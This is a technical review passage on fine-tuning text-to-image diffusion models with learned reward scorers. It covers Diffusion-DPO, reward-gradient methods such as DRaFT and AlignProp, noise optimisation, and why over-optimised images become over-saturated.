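The ideal model reweights the base model's images. Suppose the base model is equally likely to make two pictures, and one scores 0.5 higher than the other. With β = 0.25, the ideal model is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to make the higher-scoring picture as the other, and with β = 1 it is only 1.6 times as likely. It never makes an image that the base model would never make, whatever the score. A tuned network only approximates this ideal model.

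Reward-weighted training leads to a solution of the same form without an explicit penalty. In each round, the current model generates images and then trains on them with weights proportional to exp(τ · r). *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly trained round multiplies the model's distribution by these weights. After k rounds the result is proportional to p · exp(kτ · r), which is the solution above with β = 1/(kτ). Each extra round therefore acts like a weaker KL penalty, and stopping early acts like a stronger one. Fan and colleagues warn that repeated reweighting can put nearly all the probability on one kind of high-scoring image.

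### Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the exact solution to train on pairs of images without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β ln[q\*(x | c) / p(x | c)] + β ln Z(c)

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so the unknown term β ln Z(c) cancels. For a preferred image x₁ and a rejected image x₂, the loss is

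L = ln(1 + exp(−u))

u = β ln[q(x₁ | c) / p(x₁ | c)] − β ln[q(x₂ | c) / p(x₂ | c)]

The loss falls when tuning makes the preferred image more likely, relative to the base model, than the rejected one.

A diffusion model has no simple formula for the probability of a finished image. Wallace, Dang and colleagues dealt with this in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced Diffusion-DPO. They wrote the loss over the whole denoising path and then replaced it with a bound that needs only noise guesses. At each training step, the program adds noise to both images and asks the tuned model and a frozen copy of the base model to guess it. For each image it computes

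D(x) = ‖ε − ε̂_q(zₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_p(zₜ, t, c)‖²

which is negative if the tuned model guesses better than the base model. The loss becomes

L = ln(1 + exp(k · [D(x₁) − D(x₂)]))

where k combines β with the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes a close variant called D3PO, which takes the noisy latents from the model's own generation path instead of adding noise to finished images.

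The loss depends only on the difference between D(x₁) and D(x₂), so it still goes down if tuning makes both guesses worse, as long as the guess for the rejected image worsens more. The model can then become less able to produce the images that people preferred. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) adds a safeguard to the update and tests it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL.

### Results with human choices and with scorers' labels

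Wallace and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL on about 851,000 human choices from Pick-a-Pic. On PartiPrompts, a standard set of prompts, people preferred the tuned SDXL to the original SDXL with its refiner 69% of the time.

Later measurements in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) show how SDXL's scores change with Diffusion-DPO:

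| Prompts | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 0.220 → 0.226 | 0.266 → 0.271 | 0.51 → 0.76 | 5.99 → 5.99 |
| HPSv2 benchmark | 0.227 → 0.231 | 0.273 → 0.278 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 6.11 → 6.15 |
| PartiPrompts | 0.225 → 0.229 | 0.271 → 0.276 | 0.60 → 0.95 | 5.76 → 5.79 |

The HPS gain is about half a point on the published scale. If these are HPSv2 scores, the tuned model's images are predicted to be preferred about 62% of the time. The Aesthetic Score hardly changes, so training on these human choices did not move SDXL far towards the conventional scenes that LAION's predictor scores highly.

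A scorer can also replace the human voters. Wallace and colleagues relabelled the Pick-a-Pic pairs with several scorers and trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on each set of labels. Labels from HPSv2 and PickScore improved the images' appearance and their match to the prompt, as measured by other scorers. Labels from the Aesthetic Score improved appearance but reduced CLIP similarity, as expected from a score that ignores the prompt.

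Tuning on PickScore's labels worked better than tuning on the human choices PickScore was trained on. On prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, it raised the tuned model's win rate in human comparisons from 59.8% to 63.3%. A likely reason is that individual voters are inconsistent and PickScore averages over their tastes, so relabelling removes some of the noise.

### What a fixed set of pairs protects against

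In DDPO and GRPO, the model keeps producing new images for the scorer to rate. If one of them gets a high score by mistake, the next update makes that mistake more common. With a fixed set of pairs, the scorer rates only images that already exist, so the tuned model is never rewarded for new images that exploit the scorer's errors. Errors on strange, heavily optimised images don't affect training if the set contains no such images.

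A fixed set of preference pairs does not protect against bias in the pairs. If the more colourful image wins most of the comparisons, the model learns to add colour, and nothing in the pairs limits the colour to the level of the winning images. The set also goes out of date when tuning produces a new kind of fault, because no pair in it marks an image with that fault as the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the quality of language models trained directly on preference pairs also rises and then falls, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation.

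Labels from a scorer can make the problem worse, because they are more one-sided than people's. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the more colourful of two versions of a scene. The loss is then lowest at u = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and rises beyond that. If a scorer always prefers the more colourful version, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as u grows, however large β is. PRDP, a related method, avoids this by training on the size of the reward difference, which gives each pair a finite target. With Diffusion-DPO, the number of training steps limits u in practice.

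## Steering with the reward's gradient

The Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and most of the other rewards described so far are differentiable, so an optimiser can use the rate at which the score changes with each colour value in the image. These rates form the reward's gradient with respect to the image, and together they give the small change that raises the score fastest. DDPO and GRPO use only a single number for each finished image.

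A person may not notice that change. The Aesthetic Score's encoder takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. Suppose changing any one of them by one level out of 255 moves the score by 0.00001, up or down. Changing every value by one level in a random direction would typically move the score by about 0.004. Changing each value in the direction that raises the score would add 1.5 points, and the image would look the same.

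A tuned text-to-image model is more constrained than this, because every image still has to come out of its denoising network and decoder. The changes it learns are usually visible, but they follow whatever the reward responds to. For example, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues used an image classifier as the reward and tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 until the classifier labelled its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures.

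### From the score back to the weights

To change the weights, a program has to trace the score back through the decoder and every denoising step. The two lines of the DDIM step given earlier combine into

zₜ₋₁ = aₜ zₜ + bₜ ε̂(zₜ, t, c)

where aₜ = √(αₜ₋₁/αₜ) and bₜ = σₜ₋₁ − aₜσₜ. A small change in zₜ reaches the next latent through the matrix

Jₜ = aₜ I + bₜ ∂ε̂/∂zₜ

where I is the identity matrix. Let g be the reward's gradient after it has passed back through the decoder to the final latent z₀. For a sampler with T steps, the gradient with respect to the weights θ is

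∇r = g · [b₁ ∂ε̂₁/∂θ + J₁ b₂ ∂ε̂₂/∂θ + J₁J₂ b₃ ∂ε̂₃/∂θ + … + J₁J₂⋯J_T₋₁ b_T ∂ε̂_T/∂θ]

Each term is the contribution of one denoising step. The first term comes from the last step, and the term with the longest product comes from the first step, where the latent is pure noise. The gradient with respect to the starting noise is g · J₁J₂⋯J_T.

Calculating these terms requires the intermediate values of every network layer at every step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 GB of memory, so 50 chained steps would need about 1,000 GB. They first used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. This left 800,000 numbers to train instead of 800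 million and halved the memory. They then reduced the memory to 15 GB with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate values and recalculates the rest when needed. The recalculation takes extra computing time.

Truncation saves memory more directly by keeping only the first K terms of the sum, as if the latent K steps before the end were fixed. It also avoids the long matrix products that can make the gradient explode. If each matrix enlarged a typical change by 10%, a product of 49 would enlarge it more than a hundredfold. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew with K and that limiting their size only partly solved the problem.

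Three methods from 2023 cut the sum in different places:

| | ReFL | DRaFT | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| Main rewards | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score, HPSv2, PickScore | Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 |
| Steps the gradient passes through | One, chosen at random from the last ten | The last K | The last K, with K drawn at random from 0 to 50 |
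| Hardware | 8 A100 GPUs | 4 TPUv4 chips for 1.5 hours, or 16 for 8 hours | 4 A100 GPUs |

### ReFL

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) along with its scorer. In ReFL, the sampler runs normally until a randomly chosen step near the end. The program then uses a single noise prediction to estimate the clean latent ẑ₀, decodes it and scores the resulting image. The gradient passes back through that one prediction.

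The jump has to come late because early estimates of the final image are blurred. In a 40-step run, ImageReward gave uniformly low scores to estimates from the first 15 steps, and its scores separated good images from bad ones only after about 30 steps. To slow overfitting, Xu's team gave the reward a small weight and kept training on captioned pictures with the ordinary denoising loss. They had selected those pictures by aesthetic score, so the denoising loss also pushed the model towards images with high aesthetic scores.

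People preferred the tuned model to the original in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 prompts from real users and in 58.5% on 90 prompts designed to be difficult, which is a modest gain.

### DRaFT

Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT) always runs the sampler to the end, so the reward model scores only finished images. Clark and colleagues trained LoRA weights on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps of 16 images each and compared several values of K, the number of final sampling steps through which the gradient is backpropagated. The DRaFT-LV variant backpropagates through only the last step, but adds fresh noise to the finished image twice and sums the gradients to reduce their variance.

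| Training of Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.95 |
| HPSv2, all 50 steps | 30.33 |
| HPSv2, last 10 steps | 34.31 |
| HPSv2, last 5 steps | 35.00 |
| HPSv2, last step | 34.67 |
| HPSv2, DRaFT-LV | 35.36 |
| HPSv2, ReFL | 34.27 |
| PickScore, last step | 28.75 |

Clark's team found that using the gradient from only the last step worked slightly better than ReFL, although Xu and colleagues had found that it made training unstable and gave bad results. The teams' different training settings may explain the disagreement. A gradient from the last step can change the whole picture because the model uses the same weights at every step. When Clark's team switched on the tuned weights only near the end of sampling, those weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

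All the runs trained on HPSv2 score far above the range in which anyone checked HPSv2 against human preferences. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by 1.8 points, while training on HPSv2 itself with the same method raised it by 7.7. The 1.8 points are a rough estimate of how much of the larger gain reflects improvement that another reward also measures. Even they are weak evidence of real improvement, since PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same CLIP model.

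As training continued, the images improved and then deteriorated. When trained on the Aesthetic Score with animal names as prompts, the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Randomly switching off 95% of the values in the aesthetic predictor during training did not prevent this. Adding a reward for differences between images restored some variety but lowered the Aesthetic Score and could make the images overly stylised. Training on CLIP similarity also degraded the images after many steps.

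The models trained on HPSv2 and PickScore also lost variety and photorealism. Clark's team then combined these two rewards with the Aesthetic Score and trained a model for twice as long. This model nearly always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model followed less than half the time. But it sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

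### AlignProp

Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried to backpropagate the reward's gradient through all 50 denoising steps in their method, AlignProp. Within two epochs (rounds of training), the model produced the same image for every prompt. They then drew the number of steps, K, at random for each update, so early steps sometimes contributed but the full chain rarely did.

Average scores on prompts that were not used in training rose well above those of DDPO:

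| Model | Aesthetic Score, animal prompts | HPSv2, benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 5.64 | 28.6 |
| With DDPO | 6.82 | 29.3 |
| With AlignProp | 8.71 | 33.2 |

On identical hardware, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score of 28, and DDPO took about 23 hours.

In a human study of models tuned on HPSv2, people preferred AlignProp's images to the original model's 79% of the time for quality and 66% for prompt match. They preferred them to ReFL's images 71% and 65% of the time. Prabhudesai's team also found that a fixed K of 1 gave an average HPSv2 score of 29.1, compared with 33.0 for random K. This conflicts with the DRaFT results, in which using the last step alone did much better than using all 50. The teams used different learning rates, prompts and training lengths, so neither result shows conclusively how far back the gradient should go.

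Prabhudesai and colleagues explain in an appendix that the Aesthetic Score ignores the text and was trained on a relatively small dataset, so images can stop matching their prompts once the score passes a certain level. To avoid this over-optimisation, they stopped training at the seventh epoch. However, they say the scores in the table above come from 100 epochs of training. If that is correct, the 8.71 was reached long after the point where they considered it safe to stop, and it is weak evidence of the quality of the images they recommend.

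### Optimising the starting noise

The gradient can also change the starting noise while the weights stay fixed. This limits any damage from over-optimisation to one image, but every new image needs its own search. An early method, DOODL, traced the gradient through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and took about 20 minutes per image.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, made this practical by using models that generate an image in one step, such as SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, which are fast versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. With one step there is no long product of matrices. ReNO repeats the update

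ε ← ε + η ∇[K(ε) + Σ λᵢ rᵢ]

K(ε) = (d − 1) ln‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

where ε is the starting noise, d is the number of values in it, η is the step size and the λᵢ are weights for several rewards. K(ε) is largest when the length of the noise vector is √(d − 1). For a 512 by 512 image, d is 16,384 and the preferred length is about 128. Genuine random noise of this size nearly always has a length within two units of that.

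ReNO makes 50 updates and keeps the highest-scoring image along the way, which takes 20 seconds with SD-Turbo and 30 with SDXL-Turbo on an A100 GPU. Eyring's team compared the rewards on a benchmark that checks whether objects have the requested colours:

| Reward for SD-Turbo | Colour accuracy | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 5.65 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 5.75 |
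| PickScore | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 5.70 |

People preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in up to 77% of comparisons, and to 50-step SDXL in more than 60%. Images of the same prompt also became more varied, with their average similarity falling from 0.77 to 0.71 for SD-Turbo and from 0.84 to 0.76 for SDXL-Turbo. In the long DRaFT runs, images became less varied. ReNO avoided this, probably because each search starts from different noise and ends after 50 updates.

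### Keeping the noise plausible

Over-optimisation can happen even when the model's weights are fixed, because the search can find noise unlike any the model was trained on. ReNO's length rule does little to prevent this. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a length of exactly √d, so it satisfies the rule almost perfectly even though it is nothing like random noise.

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, therefore added a penalty with two parts. The first requires the values in the noise to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, as in a standard normal distribution. The second uses a Fourier transform, which splits the noise into repeating patterns of different frequencies. Genuine noise has about the same strength at every frequency, while a checkerboard concentrates its strength at one. If ε̂ₖ is the component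 at frequency k, the penalty for a group B of 16 frequencies is

| (1/16) Σ |ε̂ₖ|/√d − 0.875 |

where the sum runs over the frequencies in B and 0.875 is approximately the average for genuine noise. Penalising groups leaves individual frequencies free to vary, as they do in real noise.

The method shuffles the values before each Fourier transform. Shuffling a checkerboard destroys its pattern before the penalty can detect it, so it is not obvious why this works. Each new shuffle may push the values in a different arbitrary direction, which would gradually break up any pattern. In a test that started from a checkerboard, the full penalty produced noise-like values and a clean picture of a guitar. Penalties on the values alone left checkerboard artefacts even after 10,000 updates.

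In the main experiment, Hwang's team used a one-step version of FLUX with animal prompts and the Aesthetic Score as the reward. They used ImageReward and HPSv2 as held-out rewards. Each run had 500 updates, and every 100 updates took about two minutes on an A6000 GPU.

| Updates | Aesthetic Score, no penalty | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic Score, full penalty | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
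| 0 | 5.99 | 0.83 | 29.6 | 5.99 | 0.83 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 6.39 | 0.40 | 27.3 | 6.61 | 0.88 | 29.6 |
| 200 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 26.8 | 7.14 | 0.75 | 29.2 |
| 300 | 7.42 | 0.34 | 26.5 | 7.66 | 0.78 | 29.2 |
| 400 | 7.82 | 0.35 | 26.4 | 8.11 | 0.82 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 8.11 | 0.35 | 26.4 | 8.44 | 0.84 | 29.3 |

Without a penalty, the Aesthetic Score rose by 2.1 points while both held-out rewards fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. HPSv2 fell by 3.2 points, which corresponds to a predicted 96% preference for the original images if its temperature is 0.01. Most of the fall in the held-out rewards came in the first 100 updates, when the Aesthetic Score had gained only 0.4 points. With the full penalty, the Aesthetic Score gained more over the same 100 updates and the held-out rewards did not fall, so raising the score did not require the early losses.

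The penalty prevented the decline, but the evidence that it improved the images is weak. After 500 updates, the Aesthetic Score had risen by 2.5 points, but ImageReward was almost unchanged and HPSv2 was slightly lower. Hwang and colleagues report no human votes.

With PickScore as the reward instead, both held-out rewards rose even without a penalty. ImageReward went from 0.48 to 0.52 and HPSv2 from 27.5 to 28.8. The choice of reward therefore affects whether training without a penalty lowers the held-out scores within 500 updates, although agreement between PickScore and HPSv2 is again weak evidence.

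### Reward gradients and policy gradients at equal reward

In principle, training with either reward gradients or the policy gradients used by DDPO should lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward, although the rapid collapses in some of these runs suggest that reward gradients are more prone to over-optimisation. With the same noisy sampler and no truncation, both methods estimate the change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest. DDPO's estimate is much less precise, so it may need far more images before the model learns to exploit the subtle flaws.

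Comparisons after an equal number of steps cannot test the claim, because the gradient run will usually have reached a much higher score. DDPO reached an Aesthetic Score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images, according to corrected results that Clark and colleagues obtained from Black because the original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug. They report that DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster. If the DRaFT images look worse after the same number of steps, the reason may only be that DRaFT has optimised the reward further.

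In Prabhudesai and colleagues' study, which used HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred AlignProp's images to those of DDPO, a policy-gradient method, 82% of the time for quality and 64% for prompt match. However, AlignProp had also reached higher HPSv2 scores, so the study doesn't show which method damages images less for the same gain in score.

Methods that use no reward gradient can also fail quickly. RAFT repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-scoring images. When Xu and colleagues tested it with the same base model and reward as ReFL, its win rate against the untuned model fell from 50% after one round to 31% after two and 21% after three.

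More recent papers do not support a simple ranking either. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) reports that both kinds of method are highly prone to over-optimisation. *FewStepRL* (2026), which tunes models that need only a few denoising steps, recommends using the reward gradient wherever computing it is feasible. In its experiments, ReFL and another gradient method achieved the two highest training rewards on a mixture of three image rewards, and improved all three components. But every method ran for the same number of iterations, and training rewards cannot reveal over-optimisation.

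The noise experiment by Hwang and colleagues does allow a comparison at nearly equal reward, though only among methods that all use the gradient:

| Penalty on the noise | Updates | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 8.11 | 0.35 | 26.4 |
| Mean and variance (KL) | 500 | 8.14 | 0.42 | 27.4 |
| Mean and correlations (PRNO) | 500 | 8.08 | 0.64 | 28.3 |
| Length, as in ReNO | 500 | 8.15 | 0.77 | 28.8 |
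| Frequency of extreme values (kurtosis) | 500 | 8.05 | 0.80 | 29.2 |
| Moments and power spectrum | 400 | 8.11 | 0.82 | 29.3 |

At an Aesthetic Score of about 8.1, ImageReward ranges from 0.35 to 0.82, so the training score alone does not determine how much damage a run has done. The simple kurtosis penalty does almost as well as the full one, so the power spectrum's advantage looks small in this test.

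None of these papers makes the same comparison between a reward-gradient method and a policy-gradient method. The closest is Xue and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, in which DanceGRPO and ReFL reached almost the same HPSv2.1 score. Policy gradients can evidently raise a score as high as reward gradients can, but the scores do not show which method produced better images. A proper test would stop DDPO and DRaFT when each first reached, say, an Aesthetic Score of 7, and ask people to compare the images.

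## Why optimised images become saturated and high in contrast

When Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the images became severely over-saturated, and tuning Janus-Pro on a Human Preference Score had a similar effect. These runs cannot show whether the reward favours strong colours or the training produces them by itself. Changing the colours without training is one way to find out. *Guidance Matters* does this by raising SDXL's guidance scale, which intensifies the colours, and recording how the scores change.

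### Higher guidance and higher scores

For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 scores were:

| Guidance scale | 5.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 31.45 | 32.23 | 32.57 | 32.60 |

The score rises by 1.14 points from the first image to the last. If HPSv2's temperature is 0.01, the model predicts that 76% of people would choose the last image over the first. However, *Guidance Matters* describes image quality as already degrading under such strong guidance. That description is the team's own judgement, as they collected no human ratings.

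The team also reports averages for 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic:

| Guidance scale | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 28.51 | 0.845 | 22.50 | 6.11 |
| 7.5 | 28.90 | 0.955 | 22.63 | 6.12 |
| 8.9 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 22.64 | 6.10 |
| 13.5 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 22.40 | 6.00 |
| 15.1 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 22.61 | 5.99 |

HPSv2 and ImageReward rise steadily up to a scale of about 9. Beyond that, the two measurements conflict, perhaps because they come from separate comparisons that may have used different sampler settings. Firmer evidence comes from a larger test with 30,000 COCO captions, where raising the scale from 5.5 to 10.8 increased the average HPSv2 score from 28.73 to 29.22 but worsened FID from 13.6 to 14.2.

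The effect was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, its average HPSv2 score was 28.43 at a scale of 4.5 and never exceeded 28.56 at the higher scales tested, up to 9.6.

### How guidance changes colour and contrast

The guidance formula suggests why colour and contrast would increase together. In the DDIM sampler, the estimate of the clean latent depends linearly on the noise guess, so guidance acts on the estimate in the same way:

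ẑ₀ = ẑ₀(∅) + ω · [ẑ₀(c) − ẑ₀(∅)]

Suppose the estimate without the prompt is 0.2 in two parts of the latent, and the prompt raises one to 0.3 and lowers the other to 0.1. At a guidance scale of ω = 5.5, the values become 0.75 and −0.35, and at ω = 20 they become 2.2 and −1.8. The gap between them grows from 0.2 at ω = 1 to 1.1 and then to 4. If the values represent redness, the reds become more intense, and if they represent lightness, the contrast between light and dark increases.

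This calculation covers a single denoising step. Later steps can moderate extreme values, so the finished image changes less than calculated. The explanation of contrast is an inference, because *Guidance Matters* measured saturation but not contrast.

### Effective guidance scale

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to classifier-free guidance, often citing higher HPSv2 scores as evidence. *Guidance Matters* tests how much of their advantage comes from effectively strengthening the guidance.

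At each step, let Δ be the difference between the prompted and unprompted noise guesses, and let m be the guess that the new method uses. The method's change to the unprompted guess splits into two parts:

m − ε̂(zₜ, ∅) = ωₑ Δ + remainder

ωₑ = [m − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)] · Δ / ‖Δ‖²

The remainder is perpendicular to Δ. The effective guidance scale is ωₑ averaged over all steps. If Δ were (1, 0) and a method changed the unprompted guess by (8, 2), its effective guidance scale would be 8, and the remainder would be (0, 2). For methods that alter the latent directly, the formula is applied to the noise guess that would have produced the same latent.

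The team then compares each method with ordinary guidance twice, once at the usual scale of 5.5 and once at the method's effective scale. If a method wins less often in the second comparison, part of its original advantage came from stronger guidance. The results for SDXL on 3,200 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark include:

| Method | Effective guidance scale | HPSv2 win rate against scale 5.5 | HPSv2 win rate against the effective scale |
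|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% |

TDG was designed to demonstrate the problem. It blanks out half of the prompt's tokens to get a weaker noise prediction, then uses the difference between this and the full-prompt prediction as extra guidance. HPSv2 scores its images higher than ordinary ones two times in three, but the advantage disappears when ordinary guidance is equally strong. Z-Sampling keeps most of its advantage in the same comparison, so stronger guidance cannot explain all of it.

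The size of the drop also shows how strongly each score responds to guidance. Averaged over all eight methods in the test, the win rate fell by 11.5 percentage points under HPSv2, 7 under ImageReward, 5 under CLIP similarity and 4.5 under PickScore, but rose by 3 under the Aesthetic Score. HPSv3 has the same bias as HPSv2, but less strongly. On the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, its average drop was 6 points, compared with 11 for HPSv2.

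### A method that removes over-saturation

APG modifies guidance so that images do not become over-saturated at high scales. HPSv2 scores SDXL images made with APG above ordinary ones only about a fifth of the time, although APG should do well if the scores follow image quality. *Guidance Matters* concludes that APG gets lower scores because its colours are less saturated.

However, the averages for SDXL do not fit this conclusion. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, APG has a win rate of 20% but a higher average HPSv2 score than ordinary guidance, 28.70 against 28.51. Both can be true only if its wins are much larger than its losses. If its losses averaged half a point, its wins would have to average almost 3 points. The scores of all 22 models on the HPSv2 benchmark span only 4.3 points, so one of the two results may be wrong.

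The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are consistent with this. APG won 11% of comparisons and averaged a lower HPSv2 score than ordinary guidance (26.03 against 26.25). But stronger guidance did not always raise the score. One run with ordinary guidance at a scale of 11.2 averaged 26.00, below the result at 5.5, while another at 11.8 averaged 26.66.

### Changing only the saturation

Raising guidance changes an image's content as well as its colours. To separate the two, the *Guidance Matters* team took 20 photographs from COCO, changed their saturation to several levels and scored each version. They then ran a similar test on SDXL images made from 20 prompts at different guidance scales. For each photograph or prompt, they checked whether the score rose with saturation:

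| Images | Score | Significant positive correlation | Positive, not significant | No positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with edited saturation | HPSv2 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Photographs with edited saturation | ImageReward | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| SDXL at different guidance scales | HPSv2 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| SDXL at different guidance scales | ImageReward | 12 | 1 | 7 |

The photographs are the best evidence that these two rewards respond to saturation itself, because the objects in them stay the same. Of the 20 results, 14 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one at a 5% significance threshold.

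A correlation does not show where the score stops rising, though. If the edited versions include nearly grey ones, their low scores could produce much of the correlation, and it is reasonable to prefer normal colour to grey. The test also covered only HPSv2 and ImageReward, so it provides no evidence about PickScore or the Aesthetic Score.

### People prefer slightly stronger colour

One possible cause is that people like colours somewhat stronger than natural ones, and reward models extend this preference too far. Mullery and Whelan (2022), in *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance*, measured how people respond to changes in colour. They altered the colours of 20 photographs and left the lightness of every pixel unchanged. Their measure of colour intensity was chroma:

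chroma = √(a² + b²)

Here a is a colour's position between green and red, and b is its position between blue and yellow. Grey has a chroma of zero. Mullery and Whelan raised or lowered each photograph's chroma by one or two standard deviations of its own chroma values. Online participants saw the original and the altered version side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated the naturalness of each from 1 to 5. About 20 people rated each pair.

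A small increase in chroma raised the average rating. A larger increase or any decrease lowered it, as did exaggerating the differences between strongly and weakly coloured areas.

The study therefore measured the rise and fall only for naturalness. Liking could peak at a stronger colour than naturalness does, because someone might like a vivid sunset while knowing it looks unnatural. The study also kept lightness constant, so it cannot show how people respond to contrast between light and dark.

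### Extending a preference beyond the training data

A reward model could learn the rising part of this curve without learning the fall, if few of its training images had excessive colour. As a simple illustration, let c be the colour intensity of an image on an invented scale, and let people's true liking for it be

2c − c²

Liking is highest at c = 1 and returns to zero at c = 2. Suppose that the training images are spread evenly between c = 0 and c = 0.8, and that the reward model is a straight line fitted to people's liking by least squares. The line is

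1.2c + 0.11

| Colour intensity c | True liking | Predicted liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.91 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 2.51 |

Within the training range, the line explains 97% of the variation in liking. True and predicted liking both rise with colour throughout this range, so the line ranks every pair of images correctly, and its accuracy on a test of similar images would be 100%. But an optimiser that maximises predicted liking keeps adding colour. Past c = 1.2, people like the result less than the most colourful training image, and at c = 2 the predicted liking is 2.5 while the true liking is zero.

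The error in this example comes from images missing from the training data, not from wrong labels. If the data had covered the whole range from 0 to 2, the best straight line would have had a slope of zero, and changing the colour would not have raised the reward. Adding over-saturated images that people had rated badly should therefore reduce the bias.

HPSv2 is more flexible than a linear model, and its scores for the astronaut images do level off. They rise by 0.78 points between guidance scales of 5.5 and 10, by 0.34 between 10 and 15, and by only 0.03 between 15 and 20. HPSv2 seems to have learned that extra guidance stops helping, but only at a scale where, according to *Guidance Matters*, the images have already deteriorated. This may be because its training data lacked over-saturated images, but nobody has tested that by retraining the model.

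### Guidance also improves prompt match

Another possible cause is that strong colour and a good match to the prompt tend to appear together. *Guidance Matters* tested SDXL on OneIG-Bench, which scores several aspects of generated images. Raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 10 increased the alignment score from 0.564 to 0.594 but reduced diversity from 0.440 to 0.404. The GenEval score rose from 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 to 58.1% at 8.8.

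Part of the higher score at moderate guidance may therefore reflect a real improvement. An image that shows both requested dogs is better for many purposes than one that leaves a dog out, even if its colours are a little too strong.

If people chose the image that matched the prompt better in each training pair, and that image often had stronger colours because of higher guidance, a reward model could learn to treat strong colour as a sign of a good match. It would then reward strong colour even in images that matched the prompt no better. *Guidance Matters* suggests this explanation but does not check which guidance scales produced the chosen and rejected images.

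HPSv2 tended to give higher scores to more saturated versions of the same photograph, even though the edits left its objects unchanged, so prompt match cannot fully explain this preference. Researchers could test the training-data explanation directly by training one reward model on the original pairs and another on the same pairs with both images adjusted to equal saturation. If the second model no longer gave higher scores to saturated images, the bias came from colour differences within the pairs.

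### Small inputs

HPSv2's small input size may make colour more important relative to detail. Shrinking an SDXL image to 224 by 224 pixels combines about 21 pixels into one. If the resizing takes a simple average, the overall colour of an area stays the same, but variation that is independent from pixel to pixel falls to about 22% (1/√21) of its original strength. For example, the weave of a red coat may vanish while the coat stays just as red.

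The explanation based on input size is inferred from arithmetic, and it is incomplete. HPSv3 receives about four times as many pixels as HPSv2, yet its scores still rise with stronger guidance. PickScore and the Aesthetic Score have the same input size as HPSv2, but their scores respond less to guidance, or not at all. A small input can explain why a reward model is more sensitive to overall colour than to texture, but not why more colour raises the score.

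### Easy changes

Colour and contrast may also be easier for an optimiser to change than content. The same increase in saturation can raise the score on every prompt, whereas adding a dog helps only when the prompt asks for one.

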